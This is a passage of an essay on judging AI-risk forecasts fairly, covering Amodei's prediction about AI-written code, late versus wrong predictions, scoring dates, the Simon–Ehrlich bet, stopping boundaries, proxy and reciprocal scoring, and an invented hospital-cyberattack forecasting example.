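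The Information, a technology news site, judged in September that the forecast had not come true. Its reporters asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and the answer began with a grade of F. The answer estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code in finished products. The column appeared in the first week of the month, a few days before the six months were up, but waiting another week would not have changed the verdict.

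Amodei defended the prediction. That September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and in October he told Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim that month. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, and the post gives a chance of about 20% that AI takes over the world within ten years, so the criticism came from someone who shares many of Amodei's worries.

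Redwood Research estimated that the share of merged code (code that programmers add to the company's shared collection) was closer to 50%, with about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, might bring the company's total near 90%. By the post's interpretation, the original forecast gave about a 65% chance by the six-month mark. That would get a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

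Claims from inside Anthropic continued to exceed the company's own measurements. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for Claude's share of merged code, more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The 90% figure appeared in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. The prospectus also puts daily code per engineer from July to September at over 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the engineers' own tenth would be over four and a half times their daily output in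 2024, which is hard to believe of people who now mostly direct and review. So either Claude wrote well over 90% of the lines, or the prospectus doesn't measure contributions in lines.

| Meaning of "the code" | By 10 September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | wrong | not shown to have happened |
| Merged code at Anthropic | wrong | probably reached, 8 to 12 months late |
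| All useful code at Anthropic, with throwaway scripts | unclear | probably reached |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | probably right | right |

A careful listener in March 2025 would have understood the forecast as the top row describes it, and on that reading it was wrong. On the generous reading in the second row, it was late. Amodei could call it "absolutely true" only on the reading in the bottom row, which nobody would have thought worth announcing as a prediction about the world.

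Amodei's critics also misread the forecast's scope. He rightly complained that people thought it was false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In March he had said that programmers would still be needed for the time being. Even Redwood Research seems to have been a little early. It expected Anthropic to reach the 90% mark 9 to 15 months after the forecast, and the company was at "more than 80%" after 14.

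### Late or wrong?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition for the next twelve months. The following edition marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss, and a prediction that comes true after the twelve months is still a miss. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The graders marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was also marked wrong and later came true.

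The reason given for still counting a prediction as a miss when the event happens late is that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Also, if graders changed a miss to a hit whenever the event finally happened, every forecaster's record would improve with time, because hits could never become misses. The State of AI Report doesn't edit the wording of its predictions after publication either. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, and it says the misses were wrong more about timing than about direction. Its own staff do the grading, and they admit that this makes the partials somewhat suspect.

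A prediction that misses its deadline is wrong about the date, but the underlying claim may still be right, depending on what was happening when the deadline passed. Claude's share of Anthropic's code went from low single digits in February 2025 to perhaps half by October, so anyone with those figures could reasonably expect it to reach 90% before long. That makes "only the timing was off" a good defence of the underlying claim about Anthropic. It would have been a bad defence if the share had been stuck at 5%. Most warnings of catastrophe have no similar measurements over time, so the same defence is much harder to check when a catastrophe doesn't arrive.

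How much it matters that a prediction comes true late depends on who relied on the date. A firm that believed Amodei in March 2025 and stopped hiring programmers would have been short of staff for a year or more, but a student who believed him when choosing a four-year degree that month would have lost little.

### Revised dates

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. To revise honestly, a forecaster dates the new forecast, explains what they have learned, and leaves the old forecast in place for scoring. The AI 2027 forecasters did this when they graded their original predictions and published later timelines. A forecaster who replaces the old claim and scores only the new one is moving the goalposts.

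Amodei's record is mixed. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most of the work of software engineering, according to Fortune. This new forecast was broader than his earlier one, that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months, which still had two months to run. Making a new forecast before the last one is due is fine, but an audience that hears only the latest one never sees a deadline pass. The Davos forecast runs until January 2027, and he should have to answer for it then, whatever he has predicted since.

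He did better with a bigger claim in March 2025. He said that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote job, would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", which means between March 2027 and March 2029. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 per cent, and said that if he was wrong, people would spend ten years laughing at him. A critic who quotes only the "two years" and declares him wrong in the spring of 2027 will be changing the prediction just as much as a forecaster who quietly adds a year.

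Redwood Research worries that Anthropic won't admit it was wrong to expect powerful AI by early 2027, or will admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026. Anthropic asks the public to trust what it says about the dangers of its own models, and being reluctant to admit small errors undermines that trust. In the same post, Redwood also praises Amodei for making short-term predictions at all. If critics only ever punish people who name dates, those who warn about AI will stop naming them, and the unfalsifiable warnings that sceptics complain about will become more common.

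### Crying wolf

People who accuse AI warners of crying wolf often point to old fears about other machines. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo said in 2024 that everything from trains to electricity had once been considered the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the shaking of railway carriages could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers, with better reason, feared overhead electric wires after one killed a telegraph lineman in 1889. But these were fears of local harm. In 2008, a man in Hawaii did fear the end of the world, and went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider in case it made a black hole. Physicists had already studied the question and agreed that there was no danger.

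These cases show that people are quick to believe frightening stories about new technology. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the cases are a poor guide to whether a particular warning is right. The physicists could reassure the public about the collider because they agreed, while AI researchers disagree, and some of the most distinguished are worried. The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a better precedent for sceptics than trains are, because qualified experts raised that false alarm.

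Another version of the charge is about the warners. At the same event as Guo, the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount AI warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world didn't end. This counts against the warners only if somebody predicted that one of those systems would end the world. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was about spam and fake news, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos was about hacking. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail before 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic warners, has repeatedly declined to give a date, so he hasn't missed a deadline but can't claim credit for good timing either.

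People also mistake calls for regulation as forecasts. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits and strict security rules for models above a computing threshold so low that Meta had already released a model that exceeded it. Audits guard against harms that may be unlikely, so the harmlessness of Meta's model doesn't refute the proposal. It does suggest that the threshold was too low, and mistakes of that kind reduce goodwill.

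When the same people keep raising alarms, their record is relevant. Amodei helped develop GPT-2 at OpenAI. He says Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. In 2026 the company withheld Mythos Preview. None of these decisions was a dated forecast of catastrophe, but a critic may reasonably suspect that people in this circle expect trouble sooner than it comes, as Clark has admitted about GPT-2. That suspicion doesn't apply to people who have given warnings but had no part in those decisions.

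In Aesop's fable, the wolf does come in the end. The villagers had learned from the false alarms that the boy was unreliable, but they still didn't know how many wolves there were, so they should have sent someone else to keep watch. Independent analysis, such as Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos, plays that role for AI.

### Claiming to have been right

People who warn about AI risks and ask critics to wait for the deadline should also wait for it before claiming they were right. Amodei claimed success prematurely when he called his prediction "absolutely true", and his claim had the same fault as a premature claim of failure because he changed the prediction's scope after the result was known.

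Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, made a more careful concession in 2026. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and wrote an article for Vox about his dismay at their preoccupation with AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. His example shows how a sceptic can revise a view honestly. The old article is still public, and he explains that he was misled by assuming that financial institutions, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already have been responding if the matter were serious.

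He says his error was dismissing the idea that AI would improve quickly and change society a great deal, which the worriers were all open to. He does not count it as an error that he didn't adopt their exact assessment of AI's dangers, which they disagreed about then and still do.

Matthews also says that he now trusts this community "much, much more", but the forecasts he cites as evidence are about AI progress and money, not danger. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that were very accurate, except that they expected much lower revenues than AI companies earned. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews also names several people from the conference who went on to great success in AI, but they could have succeeded whether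 or not the danger that inspired their careers is real.

Successful forecasts of AI progress should still raise some people's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2015 someone thought human-level AI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The combined risk was 2%. If the same person is now 90% sure that such AI will arrive by then, the risk is 9%. Anyone who dismissed the warnings because the technology seemed remote, as Matthews did, should raise their estimate in the same way. But the whole increase comes from the higher chance that the AI will arrive. The 10% depends on how such systems will behave and how well people can control them, and none of the successful forecasts Matthews cites was about that.

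## How can a fair scoring date be set?

Most of the excuses Tetlock catalogued are hard to use if both sides agreed on a scoring date before they knew the outcome. Few people who forecast advanced AI have done this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

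### A procedure

A warner and a sceptic could set a date in seven steps.

1. Write down the event, the resolution criteria and the source that will decide the question.
2. If the prediction has a condition, write a test for that too, with a deadline after which the claim is void.
3. Ask both sides how likely the event is if the condition is met, and how they spread that probability over time.
4. Start the clock on the day the condition is met.
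5. Find the date by which the warner has used up 90% of that probability. Add the time needed to measure the harm and the reporting delay.
6. List the evidence that would settle the matter sooner, and the dates on which somebody will look for it.
7. Publish all of this before the clock starts, and name the person who will give the verdict.

For the third step, Tetlock and colleagues recommend first asking whether the event will ever happen. The forecaster then assumes it will and gives the dates by which it is 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened. The fifth step needs a 90% date, which the forecaster can add to that list.

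The procedure separates the condition from the event because people can agree on an overall probability while disagreeing about the probabilities behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does, while the other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. If the regime survives, their forecasts become 90% and 20%.

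Conditional questions can also be ambiguous about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of compulsory masks in a pandemic. Somebody who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if a government makes them compulsory, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. To find out what forecasters think masks do, the question should have them suppose that the rule starts immediately and nothing else changes. A question about AI attacks "if the government restricts the model" has the same ambiguity, since rising attacks might be the reason for the restriction.

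### Why 90%?

The 90% rule hardly matters if the warner has named a deadline. The three forecasters described earlier each gave a 50% chance over ten years, and 90% of that probability would be used up after 8, 9 and 9.7 years respectively, so it is simpler to score them after the full ten. The rule is for open-ended warnings. The table shows how long different amounts of probability take to use up if the annual risk is steady.

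| Annual risk | Half used up | 90% used up | 99% used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 45 years | 90 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 229 years | 458 years |

With a 90% rule, one in ten of the warnings that eventually come true will do so after the scoring date, and the grader will have to change the verdict on them from "wrong" to "late". A 99% rule cuts that to one in a hundred but doubles the wait if the risk is steady. I consider 90% a convention, and anyone who would dismantle a safeguard after a "wrong" verdict has reason to choose a higher figure.

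A forecaster who sets a very late 90% date to avoid being judged, such as 2070, will usually have to admit to a low probability for the next few years. Sceptics can then quote that probability whenever the forecaster calls the danger imminent. If a forecaster puts the risk at a steady 1% a year, the 90% date is about 230 years away, which is too late to be useful. That forecaster should make a shorter-term claim, such as a 10% chance within ten years, and accept that a single outcome will be weak evidence for or against it.

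For the sixth step, Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that people can observe. For instance, if AI systems could finish software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise that assumption. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using several early signs that each relate strongly to the long-run outcome but only weakly to each other, because three signs that always move together give little more information than one.

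### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

A scoring date agreed in advance can still give a misleading result. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would cost more in 1990, after inflation. Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb* in 1968, expected growing populations to make resources scarce. Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The price of the bundle fell substantially and Simon won.

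Environmental economics textbooks often retell the story, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked how the same bet would have gone in all the other periods between 1900 and 2008.

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Periods examined | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
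| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade Simon and Ehrlich bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the best for him was 1998 to 2008. Earlier analyses had favoured Simon. McClintick and Emmett found in 2005 that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. Perry found in 2008 that he would have won again from 1990 to 2000. Kiel and colleagues object that both analyses looked at only a few of the possible periods and left out the steep rise in prices after 2000.

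The figures from Kiel and colleagues look more decisive than they are because the ten-year periods overlap. The bets for 1980–1990 and 1981–1991, for example, share nine years of prices. The data contain only about eleven separate decades, and if each were a coin toss, Ehrlich would still have a 27% chance of winning seven or more. The data also end just after prices had soared. So Kiel and colleagues show that the choice of decade mattered a great deal, but not that Ehrlich was right about scarcity.

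Metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels, wars and speculation, so even someone with a perfect theory of scarcity would often lose a ten-year bet. Suppose Ehrlich's theory gave rising prices a 70% chance in any decade and Simon's gave them 40%. A fall would then have a 60% chance under Simon's theory and a 30% chance under Ehrlich's, so it would favour Simon's by only 2 to 1.

One remedy is to make many bets. A writer for Econlib who had won 21 public bets and lost none argued that any single bet mixes insight with luck, while a long run of wins is almost all insight. But bettors choose their bets, and someone who accepts only those with a 95% chance of success will win 21 in a row about a third of the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck.

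Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second set of bets to Simon, covering 1994 to 2004. *Truth Serum* discusses a review of how these would have turned out. The reviewers awarded Ehrlich and Schneider the bet on fertile cropland per person without finding good data, because the population was bound to grow faster than the farmland. Such a bet can't test a disagreement, since both sides should expect the same result. When the reviewers moved the end date from 2004 to the latest available data, Simon did better.

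Anyone planning to score a noisy quantity on one date should first run the test on past data, as Kiel and colleagues did, to see how often each side would have won. Comparing averages over several years also reduces the noise. A bet that compared average metal prices for 1978–82 with those for 1988–92 would have depended less on any single year.

### Looking before the final date

People will judge a forecast before its scoring date, and sometimes they should. Medical researchers face the same problem in clinical trials. If a new drug is clearly saving lives halfway through a trial, it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. But each extra look at the data makes it more likely that researchers will mistake a chance result for a real effect.

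Suppose the drug does nothing. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting that it works or does harm. If the researchers test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. (Five unrelated tests would give 23%, but each of these tests includes the patients from the ones before.)

Stopping boundaries solve this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. The table shows a common version, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing, so a smaller *p*-value is stronger evidence.

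| Look | *p*-value needed without a correction | *p*-value needed with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false positive | 14% | 5% |

Researchers pay very little for this, because the last test is nearly as easy to pass as an ordinary one.

Commentators on AI can check the data every day and write an article when the numbers support their view. Anyone could have done this with the monthly counts of job cuts that employers blamed on AI. Commentators could borrow three practices from clinical trials: setting the dates of the checks in advance, requiring a more extreme result for an early verdict, and publishing every result.

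The calculation carries over only to warnings about things people can count, such as break-ins or lost jobs. A forecast of catastrophe has one outcome, whereas a trial has hundreds of patients, so no sensible *p*-value exists for the forecast. If the catastrophe happens, the forecast comes true that day and no boundary is needed, but it takes time to establish that the catastrophe did not happen.

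Likelihood ratios are more useful for one-off predictions. If the sceptic's probabilities are correct, the chance that the evidence will *ever* favour the warner by 20 to 1 is at most 5%. The same limit applies in reverse if the warner's probabilities are correct. Both sides must fix their probabilities in advance, but they can then check the ratio as often as they like. But a ratio of 20 to 1 can take decades to reach, as it would for the sceptic and the worrier in the earlier example.

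### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Another way to avoid the wait is to compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a continually updated test of how well AI systems predict events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until such a question is resolved, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the answer is known, it replaces that score with an ordinary Brier score.

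This works because crowds usually get closer to the truth as the date approaches. A crowd knows a lot about next month's election but may know very little about AI in 2060, and a forecaster who knows more will get a bad score for disagreeing with it. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table compares someone who copied them with an imaginary forecaster who said 60%.

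| Forecast | Score against the crowd in 2022 | Score after the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, copied | 0 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.16 |

*The Copier Line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the market price on resolved questions, and that none had reliably beaten it. An AI system that just repeated the market price would therefore have outscored most entries without any judgement of its own.

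Agreement with the crowd is a fairly good sign of a forecaster's skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters. Agreement with the consensus belonged to the second most informative group, behind past accuracy and ahead of qualifications and other signs of expertise. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* tested scoring by closeness to the crowd on a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with scoring by outcomes when there were few questions, which makes sense because luck has a large effect on a handful of outcomes. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* compares each AI model with the combined forecast of other models, after pushing that forecast closer to 0 or 100%. These scores correlated strongly with later scores based on outcomes,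 though models that learned from similar text may share mistakes.

A tournament can combine both kinds of score so that unresolved questions count as well as resolved ones. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) presents this method as a faster way to find talented forecasters. Finding them sooner is useful, but it doesn't settle the unresolved questions, and when the whole crowd is wrong, the combined score will favour the wrong people.

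Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts. The organisers divide good forecasters into two teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested this by asking 1,284 people ten questions about things such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases at the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasts, and a second group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes would be drawn at random. The table gives each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

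| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

On this measure, rewarding people for predicting the panel worked as well as rewarding them for predicting actual outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, it worked slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61). Both incentives worked better than no incentive.

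All ten questions resolved within a month, so the experiment can't show that the method works for forecasts of 2050. Karger and colleagues also discuss weaknesses in the method. Three forecasters who must match each other could all give a lazy answer of zero and share the prize. One remedy is to include someone the others know is diligent. Friends on opposite teams could collude, which organisers can make harder by keeping the teams anonymous. A forecaster might leave out rare information because they expect the other team not to have it. But if each of that team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

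Shared bias is harder to fix. Karger and colleagues rely on the forecasters' good records to prevent it, but the superforecasters of 2022 had excellent records and still underestimated AI. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who privately expected faster progress would have lost points by saying so.

The method's great advantage is that it can handle questions nobody will ever be able to resolve. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. Similar teams could estimate how many attacks a restriction on an AI model had prevented. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. They caution that such scores are imperfect substitutes for the real outcome.

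### Bets on reputation

Money is a poor incentive for forecasts of extinction because, as *Forecasters* points out, somebody who predicts doom correctly will never be rewarded. The sceptic could pay first and get back a larger sum if everybody survives, but most people would rather not wait decades to be repaid. The two camps can stake their reputations much sooner if they agree on earlier events that should change their minds.

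Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, wanted to move policy disputes into tournaments with explicit forecasts, partly because people in ordinary debate have many ways to hide that they were wrong. Tetlock and colleagues later proposed rules for rival camps, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of adversarial collaboration. Each camp first explains the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. The camps then design a study together, limit in advance the excuses they may make for awkward results, and say how much each possible result would change their minds. To keep the questions fair, the camps take turns nominating questions that the other will find difficult.

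Tetlock and colleagues illustrate such a bet with the dispute over whether experts can forecast more than five years ahead. They measure the gap between experts and other forecasters, divided by the normal spread of scores. Sceptics might expect a gap of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while optimists might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the study of nuclear weapons the gap was 0.4. If both expectations are bell curves, that result favours the optimists by about 800 to 1. This can't count as a real bet, because everybody knew the result before anyone suggested these numbers, but it does show how much a camp risks by stating a narrow range.

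To enforce the bets, Tetlock and colleagues propose scorecards named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how scientists protect their central beliefs by adjusting less important ones. Independent reviewers would grade each camp on how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome results and on whether it produces new ideas that others can test. A camp fails if it dismisses results forcefully and produces few testable ideas. So someone who predicted attacks that didn't come could still say that companies had quietly improved their defences, as long as this explanation led to a new prediction, such as more break-ins at companies with old defences.

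These grades are partly subjective, so one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defence. Tetlock and colleagues accept this but expect the worst offenders to stand out. They report no trial of the scorecards. A bad grade would also matter only to people whose audience cared about it.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. In January 2027 a security researcher warns that attacks on American hospitals will double once anybody can download an AI model as good at exploiting software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. A sceptic replies that hospitals will cope. They agree on these terms:

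| Item | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Measure | Cyberattacks that force a hospital to turn ambulances away for at least 24 hours |
| Source | A public register to which hospitals must report within three months |
| Baseline | 50 attacks per half-year in 2024–26, ranging from 41 to 58, with no clear trend |
| Trigger | Anybody can download a model that matches Mythos Preview on a named test, and two outside laboratories confirm the score |
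| Void | If the trigger has not happened by 31 December 2028 |
| Event | At least 100 attacks in a half-year, with at least half of the increase coming from attacks that exploited software flaws |
| Researcher's forecast | 60% if the trigger happens |
| Sceptic's forecast | 10% if the trigger happens |
| Timing, for both | If attacks double, a 20% chance that they do so within 6 months of the trigger, 50% within 12 and 90% within 18 |

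They count all attacks, whether or not AI was involved, because investigators often can't tell. The rule about software flaws guards against other causes, such as a wave of stolen passwords. They also count each attack once, so that a single break-in at a company serving 60 hospitals doesn't determine the result by itself.

The trigger happens on 1 July 2027, and 90% of the researcher's probability falls in the 18 months from then to the end of 2028. The final test therefore covers the first half of 2029, and the register for that period will be complete at the end of September 2029. The researcher also plans two interim tests with higher thresholds, in case criminals try the new model early and lose interest before the final test.

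| Look | Half-year counted | Date of the look | Attacks needed for "right" | Verdict if there are fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interim | January–June 2028 | 30 September 2028 | 150 | open |
| Second interim | July–December 2028 | 31 March 2029 | 125 | open |
| Final | January–June 2029 | 30 September 2029 | 100 | wrong |

Neither interim look can justify calling the prediction wrong. If the first shows no increase, the researcher's confidence should fall only from 60% to about 55%, because even if a doubling is coming, there was just a 20% chance that it would have happened by the start of that half-year. If the second count is also normal, confidence should fall to about 43%.

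| Possible outcome | First look | Second look | Final count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks double after the trigger | 70 | 96 | 118 | right |
| Attacks rise a little after the trigger | 52 | 71 | 64 | wrong |
| The trigger never happens, but attacks double anyway | none | none | none | void |

In the first outcome, 48 of the 68 extra attacks in the final half-year exploited software flaws, so the prediction passes both parts of the test. A journalist who called it exaggerated in September 2028, when attacks had risen by only 40%, would have been proved wrong a year later. The researcher had given a 54% chance of a doubling in time for the final count (90% of 60%), and the sceptic had given 9%. The result favours the researcher by 6 to 1, with a Brier score of 0.21 against the sceptic's 0.83.

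In the second outcome, the prediction is scored as wrong even though attacks are 28% above the baseline. The sceptic can claim to have been right that attacks would not double, but not that the model made no difference. The result favours the sceptic by about 2 to 1. The researcher's own figures still give a 13% chance that attacks will double later, which would change the verdict from wrong to late.

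In the third outcome, no suitable model can be downloaded by the end of 2028, and criminals double their attacks using other tools. The researcher gets no credit for the attacks. A grader can score only the two sides' forecasts of the trigger, if they wrote those down. If the researcher says the warning made developers hold their models back, a developer's dated record of that decision would be good evidence.
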